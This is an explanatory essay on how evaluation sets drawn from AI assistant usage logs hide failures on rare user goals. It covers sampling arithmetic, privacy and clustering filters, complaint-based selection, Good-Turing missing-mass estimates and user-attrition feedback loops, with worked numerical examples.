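# Why evaluation sets sampled from deployment logs hide failures on rare user goals

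## What a test set drawn from usage logs measures

The developers of an AI assistant such as ChatGPT do not foresee most of the requests it receives. To estimate how often a new version will fail, they run it on an evaluation set, a fixed collection of requests, and score its answers. They can write these requests themselves, but many now prefer to take them from a usage log, the stored record of what people asked a deployed system and what it answered. A set sampled from a log gives each kind of request roughly the weight it had in past traffic, so it gives almost no weight to rare requests, however badly the assistant handles them.

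### From the log to the test set

K-Dense runs an AI agent for scientific work, a model that can run commands and edit files. By August 2026 the company had logged about 18,000 user sessions. For *K-Bench*, Brueckner, Patel and colleagues (2026) drew 200 of these sessions uniformly at random. They kept each session's first message, word for word and with its attachments, and discarded the user's later messages. Some models refuse some requests, so they kept only the 178 requests that ran to completion under all nine models they were comparing. Otherwise the models' averages would have covered different tasks. A uniform draw like this one is proportional sampling, meaning that each kind of request makes up about the same share of the sample as of the log.

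Lv, Li and colleagues (2026) wanted a program to check every result in *RealClawBench*. They started from 450,766 calls to OpenClaw, an agent that developers use to inspect code, edit files and run commands. Those calls made up 110,170 sessions, of which 76,155 used tools and 40,713 survived cleaning. Screening for quality and for whether a program could score the outcome left 5,260, and the published set has 281 tasks. For each task, the team rebuilt the user's files and rewrote the message to make sense alone. They picked candidates from the cleaned sessions, before the quality screen, so that the screen would not change the mix of work unnoticed. They also guaranteed rare categories a minimum number of places. *EnterpriseClawBench* (2026) describes a similar reduction at an AI startup, from 5,291 workplace tasks to 852, with finance, marketing, sales and HR forming a long tail behind product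 and engineering work.

### Why developers prefer logged requests

Invented prompts tend to be too neat. *Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild* (2026) used a model to generate user dialogues, found them better organised than human conversation, and had experts rewrite the user's lines. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026) criticises tests of story writing on similar grounds, because they mostly use short, static prompts such as film synopses, while real users repeatedly revise their prompts. Of the K-Dense requests, 70% came with at least one file, and many stated only part of the goal.

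Lv and colleagues sorted requests into categories and computed the total variation distance between each benchmark and the log, which is the fraction of requests one would have to move between categories to make the two mixes match. The distance was 0.27 for their own set and 0.80 for SWE-bench, a widely used test of models' ability to fix issues in software repositories. Some of their set's closeness is automatic because its tasks came from the same log, but the distances barely changed (0.26 and 0.82) when the team compared both sets with later sessions that had supplied no tasks. The distances measure closeness to one group of users, since all the sessions came from employees of the organisation that ran the deployment.

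*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) gives further reasons for sampling real conversations uniformly. Handwritten prompts cover only what their writers think of, and prompts that developers pick for difficulty don't represent real use. Models can also distinguish tests from real use. When asked to classify transcripts, GPT-5.2 labelled at least 98.9% of those from each traditional evaluation as tests, compared with about 5% of ordinary conversations.

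Last month's requests are the best starting point for estimating what fraction of next month's requests will go wrong. *AI Evals*, a guide for engineers who build AI products, warns that synthetic data cannot show how common a failure is in production. In GitHub's *How to evaluate LLMs before production*, engineers testing a model that screens alerts about leaked passwords and keys take a compatible approach, using synthetic cases to fill gaps in production-like data.

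### Goals and their wording

A user goal is what a person wants done, as distinct from the wording of the request. *How Systems Treat Intent* (2026) similarly distinguishes the distant end state a user wants from the concrete operation the user asks for. In *Understanding the Relationship between Searchers' Queries and Information Goals*, Downey, Dumais and colleagues (2008) describe a web searcher who types "peanut butter", reads an encyclopedia page, misspells a second query, corrects it and ends up at sandwich recipes. The three queries look different in a log, but the searcher probably had one goal throughout.

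A rare query can have a common goal, and a common query can have a rare one. The misspelling "webmb" is an unusual way to reach WebMD, a very popular health site, while "prisons" is an ordinary query but a poor route to the seldom-visited site of Florida's corrections department. Downey and colleagues separated the two kinds of rarity in search logs from June 2006 and found that 64% of first queries succeeded when the goal was common and 27% when it was rare. They counted a query as successful if the searcher clicked a result and did not search again, and they inferred the goal from the last result clicked, so both measures are rough. The data are also old and concern search engines, but they show a system serving rare goals much worse than common ones, a gap that a test set sampled from logs is poorly suited to reveal.

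A log records what users request but not their goals, so someone has to infer the goals. *Taxonomy of User Needs and Actions* (Shelby, Diaz and Prabhakaran, 2025) sorts the visible requests in 1,193 conversations into 57 types and cautions that very different motives can produce the same request. Someone also has to decide how narrow the categories should be. In OpenAI's own breakdown of ChatGPT use, reproduced in *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), four categories (practical guidance, seeking information, writing and technical help) account for 80.8% of the traffic. Hardly anything is rare when categories are that broad, and if they are narrow enough, every request is unique. The useful categories for finding failures are between these extremes and group requests that tend to fail for the same reason.

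### Populations, frames and shares

Survey statisticians distinguish the target population, which is the full set of units they want information about, from the sampling frame, which is the list they draw the sample from. In the standard example, given in Statistics Canada's *3.2 Sampling*, a survey that picks households from a list of telephone numbers leaves out every household without a telephone. A bigger sample does not help. Statistics Canada's *Coverage and frames* defines coverage by what one would learn from surveying every unit on the frame, and even that survey would miss those households.

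An evaluation set drawn from usage logs is sampled only from the usable part of the log. Williams and colleagues used conversations only from ChatGPT users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve models. They excluded temporary chats, employee and business accounts, traffic from the API and the coding product Codex, and any conversation with an attached file. They say their estimates best represent the conversations that remained. At K-Dense, excluding conversations with attached files would have removed 70% of the test set.

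The target population could be the requests users will send next month, or the requests they would send if past failures had not discouraged them. A goal's logged share is its share of recorded requests, while its demand share is its share of the requests users would send without that discouragement. Developers can count logged shares once they have sorted the log into goals, but they have to estimate demand shares from other evidence.

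A goal's share of a usage log reflects the number of requests, not the number of people who made them. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) finds that ten templates account for over 15% of WildChat-4.8M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Each template is a long opening passage that many conversations repeat exactly. A few automated scripts can make up more of a log than a very large number of people with unusual requests.

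### The failure-rate identity

Suppose every request belongs to exactly one goal. Write pᵢ for the share of requests that pursue goal i and fᵢ for the fraction of those requests on which the assistant fails. The overall failure rate R is then

R = p₁f₁ + p₂f₂ + … + pₙfₙ

The overall failure rate is exactly the sum of each category's share of requests multiplied by its failure rate, whatever the assistant or the users are like. Lv and colleagues define one of their scores the same way, using pass rates and each category's estimated share of real sessions. Logged shares give the failure rate over the requests people sent, while demand shares give the rate over the requests they would have liked to send.

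If a goal makes up 0.05% of traffic and the assistant fails on it 60% of the time, it adds 0.0005 × 0.6 = 0.0003, or 0.03 percentage points, to the overall failure rate. Fixing all of those failures would lower an overall rate of 3% to 2.97%. A goal with 5% of traffic would raise the overall rate by the same amount if its own failure rate rose from 2% to 2.6%.

The figure of 0.03 points is a sound measure of what fraction of requests fail, but a poor measure of whether users have any goal the assistant cannot meet. Users with that goal see a failure rate of 60%. Averaging over goals rather than requests comes closer to measuring this, which is why Lv and colleagues report averages over task types and subtasks beside their headline score.

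### Rare goals and rare failures

A rare goal accounts for a very small share of logged requests, whereas a rare failure is one that seldom occurs, however common the goal behind the request. The identity can hide this difference because it multiplies each goal's share by its failure rate. The goal above, with 0.05% of traffic and a 60% failure rate, adds 0.03 percentage points to the total, as does a goal with 10% of traffic and a 0.3% failure rate.

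Testers have to look for failures on the common goal and the rare goal in different ways. The log contains plenty of requests for the common goal, but testers need about 1,000 of them to have a 95% chance of seeing even one failure. For the rare goal, three requests give a 94% chance, but it is hard to get those three requests or to know to look for them.

Much of the advice on "rare cases" concerns rare failures rather than rare goals. Williams and colleagues observe that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of 1 million. They propose skewing the sample towards conversations likely to go wrong and correcting for the skew. *AI Evals* recommends searching logs for signals that accompany a known failure, such as repeated retries, unusually long sessions or a particular sequence of tool calls. These searches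 can turn up a rare goal by luck. But a brief, confident, wrong answer to an unusual legal question may produce none of those signals, especially if the user does not know it is wrong.

### Three ways a goal goes missing

A goal may have few logged cases because people seldom ask for it. The log is then accurate, but a proportional sample of ordinary size picks up one such request or none. Since the log contains these requests, developers can sample more of them than their share would give, as Lv and colleagues do when they reserve places for rare categories.

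A goal may also make up a smaller share of the log than of user demand. One participant in *MonitrLLM* (2026), a study in which people reported on their own use of chatbots, got frustrated and "just resorted to simple tasks" that ChatGPT could do well. The log will underrepresent whatever that person wanted to do before. Extra sampling of such goals can reveal failures, but weighting the results by each goal's share of the log underrepresents those goals again. Correcting this requires estimating demand from evidence outside the log and weighting the results by that estimate.

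Some goals have no logged cases at all. Perhaps the product lacked the feature, nobody thought it worth trying, or the people with those goals use accounts that the sampling frame leaves out. Williams and colleagues similarly acknowledge that old prompts may not reveal the risks that come with a new model's new abilities, and that skewed sampling will not help. Reweighting cannot help either, because there are no cases to reweight. Evaluators have to collect requests for these goals from another source or write them.

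### An example with 520 goals

A made-up log with 520 user goals illustrates these effects numerically. Twenty common goals together account for 90% of traffic. The other 500 are rare, at 0.02% of traffic each, and the assistant does badly on 50 of them.

| Goals | Share of log, each | Share of log, together | Failure rate | Points added to overall rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 common | 4.5% on average | 90% | 2% | 1.80 |
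| 450 rare, mostly working | 0.02% | 9% | 5% | 0.45 |
| 50 rare, mostly failing | 0.02% | 1% | 80% | 0.80 |
| All 520 | | 100% | | 3.05 |

The overall failure rate is 3.05%. The 50 bad goals account for 1% of the traffic and 26% of the failures, so as a group they matter even when goals are weighted by traffic. If developers lowered the failure rate on all 50 to 5%, the rate for the other rare goals, the overall rate would fall to 2.30%. But the failures may have a different cause for each goal, and lowering the rate to 5% on one goal reduces the overall rate by only 0.015 percentage points. Lowering the failure rate on an average common goal from 2% to about 1.67% would have the same effect.

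The example is simpler than any real log, where shares decline gradually and requests are not labeled by goal. It also assumes, for now, that each goal's share of the log equals its share of demand. All 50 bad goals therefore appear in the log in the right proportion, and only random sampling can leave them out of the test set. A proportional sample of 1,000 requests contains, on average, 0.2 requests for each bad goal.

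## How rare goals drop out between the log and the test set

Before drawing a test set from the log, developers usually leave out some users, delete repeated text, sort the remaining conversations into groups, or pick out the ones that look problematic. Each step changes which goals can reach the test set. Suppose the log in the 520-goal example holds 100,000 conversations, each with one goal. Every rare goal then has 20 conversations, and the 50 bad goals have 1,000 in total.

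### Consent and privacy exclusions

Developers can test only on conversations they are allowed to use. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes Anthropic's tool of the same name, which summarises how people use its Claude models. The published results exclude business customers, including everyone who reaches Claude through the API, the interface that other companies' software uses. In 2026 Anthropic ran the tool, renamed Anthropic Insights, for research groups at Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation organisation METR, on about 250,000 conversations each. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) lists the same exclusions and adds that conversations with the coding agent Claude Code came only from consumers who had agreed to let their data improve the company's models. OpenAI applies similar exclusions to the conversations it replays.

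Leaving business customers out of the log can make some goals rarer in it, as well as making the log smaller. A goal such as reconciling two companies' invoices probably turns up mostly on business accounts. If 18 of its 20 conversations come from those accounts, the exclusion leaves two.

Filters on content can be even more selective. *The Prompt Is Not the Query* (2026), which studies how requests develop over several turns, leaves out every conversation in the public PRISM collection that is flagged for personal information. This protects people, but for some goals nearly every conversation contains personal details. Tamkin and colleagues found that Anthropic's safety classifiers often wrongly flagged conversations about CVs and job applications, and they suspect the personal details in those documents were the cause. The classifiers also wrongly flagged security-related programming questions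 and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures. Anthropic was checking its classifiers, not building a test set, but a team that discarded every flagged conversation would lose these goals far faster than others. In the example, removing 5% of the log at random takes about one conversation from each rare goal, while removing the same number of conversations (5,000) from rare goals alone could eliminate 250 of those goals.

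Some exclusions remove failures directly. K-Dense kept only the requests that all nine models completed, and so discarded 22 that at least one model did not complete.

### Removing duplicates

Removing duplicates usually increases rare goals' share of the log, because repeated text comes mostly from scripts and popular templates like those in WildChat-4.8M. If developers delete 30,000 duplicates from the common goals in the example, the log shrinks to 70,000 conversations and each rare goal's share rises from 0.02% to almost 0.03%.

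The effect of deduplication depends on the log and on what counts as a duplicate. In *The Prompt Is Not the Query*, deleting exact duplicates from PRISM removed only seven conversations and changed none of the rounded results. Looser rules that also delete similarly worded requests can remove more rare goals, because those requests can have different goals. Two requests to translate a tenancy agreement may differ only in the target language, and the assistant may handle one language well and the other badly. Deduplication also undercounts a rare goal if everyone who has it uses the same form. Twenty identical requests from 20 employees of one firm would become a single test case.

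Either way, the developers have changed the shares in the failure-rate identity. A test set drawn after deduplication measures the failure rate over distinct requests, which can differ from the rate over traffic.

### Clustering and minimum group sizes

Analysts cannot read 100,000 conversations, so they group similar ones and read descriptions of the groups. Clio has a model summarise each conversation, then converts the summaries into lists of numbers that are close together when the meanings are similar. It groups these lists with the standard k-means algorithm, and a model writes a title and description for each group. Tamkin and colleagues keep a group only if it exceeds a minimum number of conversations and of separate accounts. Anthropic explains in its public introduction to Clio that topics with few users might be specific to individuals, so showing them could expose someone.

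Google set a minimum of 50 conversations for a study of image generation. In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) sorted 2.1 million conversations into about 800 clusters after removing any they could not classify. Among the recreational clusters, they kept only those that matched social media trends they had already identified from press coverage, social media and blog posts. This suited their purpose of comparing clear examples of known uses, but anyone planning tests from the results would find no recreational use that had not already been noticed.

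The same minimum can be harmless or severe, depending on sample size. Fifty conversations are 0.0024% of Google's 2.1 million. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026) also uses a minimum of 50, which is 2.5% of its 2,000 records. In the example log, a minimum of 50 removes all 500 rare goals if each forms its own cluster. These goals make up 10% of the traffic and 41% of the failures, so removing them lowers the measured failure rate from 3.05% to 2%.

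But a rare goal often does not form its own cluster. K-means puts every conversation in some cluster, and 20 conversations about a rare goal are likely to end up in a larger cluster of similar conversations. In *Urania*, Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025) built a simplified version of Clio and chose the number of clusters so that the average one held about 150 conversations. At that size, 20 requests about contesting a water bill might sit in a cluster labelled "help with formal letters". Developers could still sample one of them, but they would not know from the label to look for it. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that their method can group rare topics poorly and that broad labels can obscure important subtopics.

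#### What a privacy guarantee implies for rare goals

Google's and Liu's methods use differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one record can affect what analysts publish. In its simplest form, adding or removing one conversation can change the probability of any given output by a factor of at most e^ε, where a smaller ε means stronger privacy. For k conversations, the factor is at most e^(kε). Tucker-Ray and colleagues report a total ε of at most 0.04, so 50 conversations can change a probability by a factor of at most e², or about 7.4. If a published summary would mention a goal by accident in 1 of 10,000 runs, adding 50 real conversations about that goal can raise the figure to at most 7.4 in 10,000. Any method with this guarantee has to hide goals that appear in only a few conversations.

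Liu and colleagues measured the loss on a public set of chatbot conversations by comparing the topics in their private summaries with those in summaries from their simplified version of Clio. Without privacy noise, their method recovered 91% of the topics. It recovered 72% at the loosest of four privacy settings and 8% at the strictest, while the number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300. The first tightening removed only 11% of the summaries but cut topic coverage by 36%. They suspect that some types of conversation dropped out systematically, but they could not tell which. They attribute much of the loss to their clustering algorithm, which produced fewer usable clusters as the noise increased, so a better algorithm might lose less.

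A model acting as judge nonetheless chose the private summaries in 62% to 70% of comparisons. It judged how well each summary described a given conversation, and a summary can do that well even when whole topics are missing from the collection. Checking individual summaries therefore does not reveal that coverage has collapsed.

#### From usage summaries to tests

Privacy thresholds can affect tests as well as publications. *Understanding Aggregate Trends for Apple Intelligence Using Differential Privacy* describes how this happens with Genmoji, a feature that draws custom emoji from a written prompt. Apple checks whether the devices of people who have opted in have encountered a particular fragment of text, and the devices sometimes send a random response. Apple adds enough randomness that hundreds of people must use a term before the company can discover it. It then uses the popular prompts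 it finds to evaluate changes to its models.

For longer texts such as emails, Apple generates synthetic messages and sends numerical representations of them to the devices. Each device reports, again with noise, which message is closest to a sample of its user's recent emails. Apple then uses the messages that devices choose most often to produce training or test data. An unusual email still has a closest synthetic message, so it adds to the count for a more ordinary kind of email.

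Anthropic relied on usage clusters to reduce needless refusals, according to a Clio team member quoted by the software developer Simon Willison. Staff looked at the clusters' topics, not the conversations, then hired people to write data on those topics and generated more synthetically. Staff would not have seen a topic that fell below the threshold.

*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) builds a test set from topic clusters. A model scores each prompt on seven qualities, such as specificity and domain expertise. The pipeline then discards clusters with a low average score and samples evenly from the rest. Even sampling favours small topics that survive, but a well-written request for a rare goal is discarded if most of the other prompts in its cluster are trivial.

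Developers can avoid these losses inside their own company. Anthropic turns off Clio's minimum sizes when it searches for abuse, and limits who can see the results. Even so, Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is "not useful for identifying rare (but possibly very consequential) patterns", because it looks for patterns across many conversations. Anthropic plans to raise the minimums substantially for data it shares with outside researchers, after auditors linked one cluster to a popular open-source project, though not to any person. Outsiders who plan tests from such data will then see fewer rare goals.

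### Selecting by complaints and other flags

Many teams look for conversations that went wrong and turn those into tests, rather than sampling at random. Husain and Shankar (2025), in *How can I efficiently sample production traces for review?*, compare common ways of choosing these conversations. Choosing by negative feedback misses problems that users don't report, and an automatic classifier favours problems it can already detect. Extreme values, such as a very slow response, may have nothing to do with quality. They recommend including some randomly chosen conversations in every batch, so that reviewers can find failures that current signals miss.

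In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) estimated how many problems users don't report. They used WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT from April 2023 to May 2024. They started with its 478,498 English conversations, removed immediate refusals and anything tagged as adversarial, explicit or unclassifiable, then drew 100,000 of the rest at random.

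AI models labelled the conversations in two stages. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 first marked each turn for 63 signals, such as a factual error by the assistant or frustration from the user. Opus then used a report of those signals, without the conversation, to label whether a failure had occurred and whether the user had reacted to it.

Opus classified 62,557 of the conversations (63%) as failures. Of these, 79% were invisible, meaning the user gave no overt sign of a problem, and 12% were visible. The other 9% were mixed, with the user reacting to some problems and missing others. In the most common pattern, the user stopped replying without getting what they wanted. The next most common were plausible answers to a different question from the one the user meant, and confident wrong answers that the user accepted.

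#### How far to trust the 79%

The figure depends heavily on short conversations. In 63% of the sample, the user sent only one message and so had no later chance to complain. Among conversations with more than one user message, the invisible share of failures was 50%. That is a better estimate of how often people stay silent while still talking to the assistant, but developers who rely on complaints must also account for the short conversations.

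The labels are also less certain than the agreement between models suggests. On a test sample of 10,000 conversations, Opus and GPT-5.4 agreed on 94% of failure labels when both worked from the signal reports, but on 86% when they read the conversations directly. Two models reading the same report can agree even if the report is wrong. Agreement on some of the underlying signals was only moderate. Cohen's kappa for factual errors was 0.49, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

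WildChat's users received free access in return for letting researchers publish their conversations, and heavy users supply much of the traffic. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* (2026) reports that casual and creative use is more common in WildChat than in Claude's traffic. Some questions that Anthropic's research partners had tested successfully on WildChat produced misleading categories on Claude conversations. The split between visible and invisible failures could also differ between products.

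To see whether newer models fail less, Potts and Sudhof took 2,000 single-message conversations and generated new answers with four models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The failure rate fell from 41.7% for the original answers to under 10% for the newer models, and the vast majority of the remaining failures were still invisible. The drop is good evidence of progress on these requests, but the finding that most failures stay invisible is weaker, because no user saw the new answers or had a chance to object.

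#### What complaints leave out

Some failures are more likely to be visible than others. Among the ten most common subject areas, Potts and Sudhof found that visible failure was most strongly associated with software development, where users can often run the code and see that it doesn't work. A tenant who is given a wrong explanation of a local housing rule can't test it that way.

The study does not compare rare goals with common ones. Other evidence suggests that failures on rare goals may be harder to notice. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) reviews research on facts that seldom appear in training data, such as local statutes and rare diseases. Models get these facts wrong more often, and frequently give a fluent false answer instead of expressing doubt. The review covers rare facts rather than rare goals, but people with unusual goals will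 often need unusual facts.

In the example, the log of 100,000 conversations contains 3,050 failures, including 16 for each of the 50 bad goals, or 800 in total. If users visibly react to 12% of failures on every goal, the log holds 366 visible failures, and about 44 of the 50 bad goals have at least one. Reading all the complaints would then find far more bad goals than a random draw of 1,000 conversations, because the complaints come from the entire log. But if users of the bad goals notice only 2% of failures, about 14 of the 50 have a visible failure.

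The 36 would be hard to find with any method that relies on user complaints, and failures that users never notice would stay hidden however large the log grew. A test set built from complaints can show whether a new model fixes the failures users noticed in the old one, but not how often the new model fails overall. A model that passes every test in the set may still give wrong answers that nobody questions. The number of complaints is also an unreliable measure of improvement, because it falls both when a model makes fewer mistakes and when its mistakes become more convincing.

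### The arithmetic of the draw

Suppose the developers avoid all these losses and draw conversations at random from the full log. If a goal has share p, each draw misses it with probability 1 − p. The probability that n independent draws all miss it is therefore

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a goal makes up 0.02% of traffic, the probability that it is absent from a sample of 1,000 is 0.9998¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.82. On average, about 41 of the 50 bad goals never appear in the test set.

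A test set reveals a bad goal only if the goal appears in it and the assistant fails. The probability that a random request belongs to a particular bad goal and fails is 0.0002 × 0.8 = 0.00016. The chance of at least one such failure in 1,000 draws is 1 − 0.99984¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.15, so on average about 7 of the 50 bad goals produce a failing test. The table gives the averages for other sample sizes.

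| Requests drawn | Chance of missing a given bad goal | Bad goals that never appear | Bad goals with at least one failing test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | 96% | 48 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 82% | 41 | 7.4 |
| 5,000 | 37% | 18 | 28 |
| 10,000 | 14% | 6.8 | 40 |
| 20,000 | 1.8% | 0.9 | 48 |

A developer needs to sample about 15,000 requests for a 95% chance of including one particular rare goal, and about 34,400 for the same chance of including all 50 bad goals. Running a model on that many requests may be affordable, but someone also has to judge the answers, and 90% of them would be for the 20 common goals.

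Even the bad goals that produce a failing test are easy to overlook. The sample of 1,000 contains about 30 failures, of which 8 come from bad goals. Those 8 are spread over about 7 goals, so nearly all look like isolated mistakes. The results don't distinguish a goal on which the assistant fails 80% of the time from one on which it fails 5% of the time and happened to fail once.

Running the same prompt several times would help separate the two. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) applies the same formula to repeated answers. If a prompt leads to failure with probability p, then N answers contain no failure with probability (1 − p)^N, so seeing no failures does not prove that p is zero. Repetition reveals more about prompts already in the set but does not add new goals.

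Real logs can be harder to cover than the example. In its January report on the economic uses of Claude, Anthropic (2026) counted more than 3,000 distinct work tasks and found that the ten most common accounted for 24% of the sampled conversations. The other tasks therefore averaged about 0.025% each, close to the 0.02% in the example. Even if they all had equal shares, which is the easiest case for a random sample to cover, 1,000 draws would miss about 2,300 of them. Tasks are not quite the same as goals, but this gives a rough idea of how much a sample of ordinary size leaves out.

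### Estimating the traffic that a sample missed

Developers don't know the shares of goals they have never seen, so they cannot apply the formula to them. They can, however, estimate how much traffic those goals account for in total. Statisticians call this total the missing mass. *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) traces the problem to Alan Turing and Irving J. Good, who worked on it at Bletchley Park in the 1940s. The Good–Turing estimate is

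missing mass ≈ (number of goals seen exactly once) / n

The fraction of sampled requests whose goals appear only once estimates the chance that the next request will bring a new goal. To see why, suppose we set aside each of the n requests in turn and check whether its goal appears among the other n − 1. The goal will be missing from the others exactly when it appears once in the full sample, so this fraction measures how often a request brings a goal that the rest of the sample lacks.

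In the example, each rare goal has a 16.4% chance of appearing exactly once in 1,000 draws, so about 82 of the 500 do. The common goals appear about 45 times each on average, so they add almost nothing to this count. The estimate is therefore 82/1,000, or 8.2%. About 409 rare goals are missing, each with 0.02% of traffic, so the true figure is also about 8.2%. The next request with a new goal should arrive after about 12 more draws. *STADS* (2018) uses the same calculation in software testing to estimate how many more inputs a tester will need before finding something new.

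#### How accurate the estimate is

Averaged over many samples, the estimate is too high by at most 1/n, or 0.1 percentage points in the example. The estimate from a single sample can be further off. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) cites a bound that holds for any set of shares, but with 1,000 draws it guarantees only an error below about 16 percentage points with 95% probability. The typical error in the example is about one percentage point. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) nevertheless warns of extremely high variance, so small differences between estimates are weak evidence of a real difference.

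The guarantee assumes independent draws. Requests drawn at random from a log are close enough to independent, but consecutive requests are not, because people often send several in a row for the same goal. These repeats leave fewer goals with exactly one request, which makes the estimate too low. *Just Wing It* (2024) notes that earlier work had shown the estimate to succeed only under restrictive conditions when each item in a sequence depends on the one before.

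The estimate also depends on how finely requests are divided into goals. It is zero with four broad categories, because each appears many times, and 100% if every request counts as its own goal, because each appears only once. Readers therefore need the list of categories to interpret an estimate of 8%. Labelling errors that create false one-off goals will also inflate the estimate.

#### From unseen goals to unseen failures

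A single case is a weak test of a goal, so developers may want to know how much traffic belongs to goals with too few cases, as well as to goals with none. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the Good–Turing idea to this question by setting a minimum number of cases per category. If the minimum is three, almost all of the 10% of traffic with rare goals belongs to goals that have too few cases in a sample of 1,000.

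*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) applies the idea to failures instead of goals, bounding the probability that users will encounter a kind of failure that testers have not yet seen. The bound stays valid if testers check results as they go and stop when they choose, whereas the ordinary Good–Turing estimate assumes a sample size fixed beforehand.

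Suppose, in the example, that each goal has its own single kind of failure and that the common goals have equal shares. After 1,000 tests, about 1.9% of future requests will still fail in a way that never appeared in testing. The overall failure rate is 3.05%, so about three fifths of the failures that users meet will be new to the developers, even though the test set gave an unbiased estimate of the overall rate.

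#### Goals that are not in the log

Good–Turing estimates what further draws from the same source would bring. A goal with no conversations in the log can never be drawn, so it changes neither the number of goals seen once nor the missing mass estimated from that number. If the example also included 30 goals that users want but have never asked for, the estimate would still be 8.2%.

Filtering can make coverage look perfect. If a minimum cluster size of 50 removes all 500 rare goals before sampling, a sample of 1,000 requests will contain each of the 20 common goals about 50 times. No goal appears exactly once, so the Good–Turing estimate of unseen traffic is zero, even though the filter removed 10% of the traffic and all 50 bad goals.

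## How failures change what users ask next

The example with 520 goals assumes that each goal's share of the log equals its share of demand. That assumption is least plausible for goals the assistant handles badly, because people who keep getting bad answers may stop asking. A failure would then reduce the number of logged requests that could reveal it.

### The loop through testing

Each of the 50 bad goals starts with 20 of the log's 100,000 conversations, and 16 of those fail. Suppose half the people with one of these goals stop bringing it to the product, either because they leave or because they now use the product only for other things. The next log of the same size holds 10 conversations with that goal, so the goal's share of the log falls from 0.02% to 0.01%. The chance that a proportional sample of 1,000 requests contains a failing test for the goal falls from 15% to 8%.

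Fixing the failures on this goal also looks less worthwhile, because it would now lower the overall failure rate by 0.008 percentage points instead of 0.016. If developers therefore don't fix them, the next users with this goal will face the same 80% failure rate, and some of them will give up too.

Some practitioners already assume this loop exists. According to the developer blog post *Your Eval Set Only Has Problems You Already Solved* (tianpan.co), someone whose request fails badly sends it once and leaves, so the log contains a single case that looks like a one-off. In the post's opening scenario, a team's test score rises from 0.81 to 0.87 in a quarter while active users fall by 2%. The post offers no data to support its hypothesis.

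Failures reduce a goal's share of the log only if users notice them. Someone who accepts a wrong answer about housing law has no reason to stop asking such questions, so these questions stay as common in the log, although nobody reports the failure.

This loop hides an existing failure, which may then last longer, but it doesn't make the assistant worse at the goal. If developers also train new models on the log, though, a goal with fewer conversations supplies fewer training examples, and the next model may handle it worse than the last.

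### What happens when dissatisfied users leave

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, model how a system's errors change who uses it. In each round,

users next round = current users × retention(failure rate) + new arrivals

Retention is the fraction of current users who stay, and it falls as the failure rate rises. The paper is about groups of people, such as speakers with a minority accent who use a speech recogniser. The formula also fits goals if "users" means the people who currently use the assistant for a particular goal. Someone can then stop using it for one goal and still use it for others.

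Hashimoto and colleagues are concerned with systems that developers keep retraining. For the loop through testing, it is more useful to suppose that the model stays the same. The following derivation is an addition to their paper, using one of its retention rules. Suppose each user makes one request per round and leaves if it fails. Retention is then 1 − R, where R stands here for the failure rate on a single goal. The number of users N stops changing when

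N = N × (1 − R) + arrivals

which gives

N = arrivals / R

If two goals each attract 100 new users per round, and the assistant fails 5% of the time on one and 50% on the other, their user numbers settle at 100/0.05 = 2,000 and 100/0.5 = 200. The table shows how they reach those levels if both goals start with 100 users.

| Round | Users with the 5% goal | Users with the 50% goal | Share of log for the 50% goal | Failure rate in the log |
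| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 50% | 27.5% |
| 1 | 195 | 150 | 43% | 24.6% |
| 5 | 530 | 197 | 27% | 17.2% |
| 10 | 862 | 200 | 19% | 13.5% |
| 20 | 1,319 | 200 | 13% | 10.9% |
| Long run | 2,000 | 200 | 9% | 9.1% |

The failure rate in the log falls by two thirds, although the model never changes. If developers weighted the two goals by new arrivals, the rate would stay at 27.5%. They could not spot the problem by looking for a goal that is losing users, because the number of people with the badly served goal doubles. Its share falls only because the other goal accumulates users much faster.

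In the long run, each goal gains and loses 100 users per round. Under this rule, each lost user corresponds to one failed request, so both goals produce 100 failures per round. A developer who ranked goals by number of logged failures would see a tie between a goal that fails 5% of the time and one that fails 50% of the time.

When the model changes, the logged failure rate jumps or drops, then moves most of the way back as the mix of users changes. If an update makes the assistant fail every time on the worse goal, the logged rate rises from 9.1% to 13.6%, then falls to 9.5% a round later because the disappointed users have left. If a repair instead cuts that goal's failure rate from 50% to 25%, the logged rate drops to 6.8%, then climbs to 8.3% as more of those users stay. A team watching the logged rate might think the repair was wearing off.

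#### How much depends on the retention rule

Real users are probably more forgiving than this. Suppose 10% of users leave each round for unrelated reasons, and only one failure in five causes a user to leave. The user counts for the two goals then settle at 909 and 500, and the logged failure rate is 21%. If 90% leave for unrelated reasons instead, the logged rate is 26.4%, close to the arrival-weighted 27.5%. The distortion is therefore small in a product that most people try once or twice, but it grows when satisfied users stay for years.

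The model also treats arrivals as fixed. If disappointed users warn their friends, fewer people with the badly served goal will try the assistant, and even the arrival-weighted rate will understate the problem. Developers who want to correct for the loop by reweighting therefore need evidence about demand from outside their own user base.

### The loop through training

If the model doesn't change, a goal's share falls but levels off above zero, because new users keep arriving. Hashimoto and colleagues show that retraining the model can be worse than leaving it unchanged, because it can create a badly served group where none existed.

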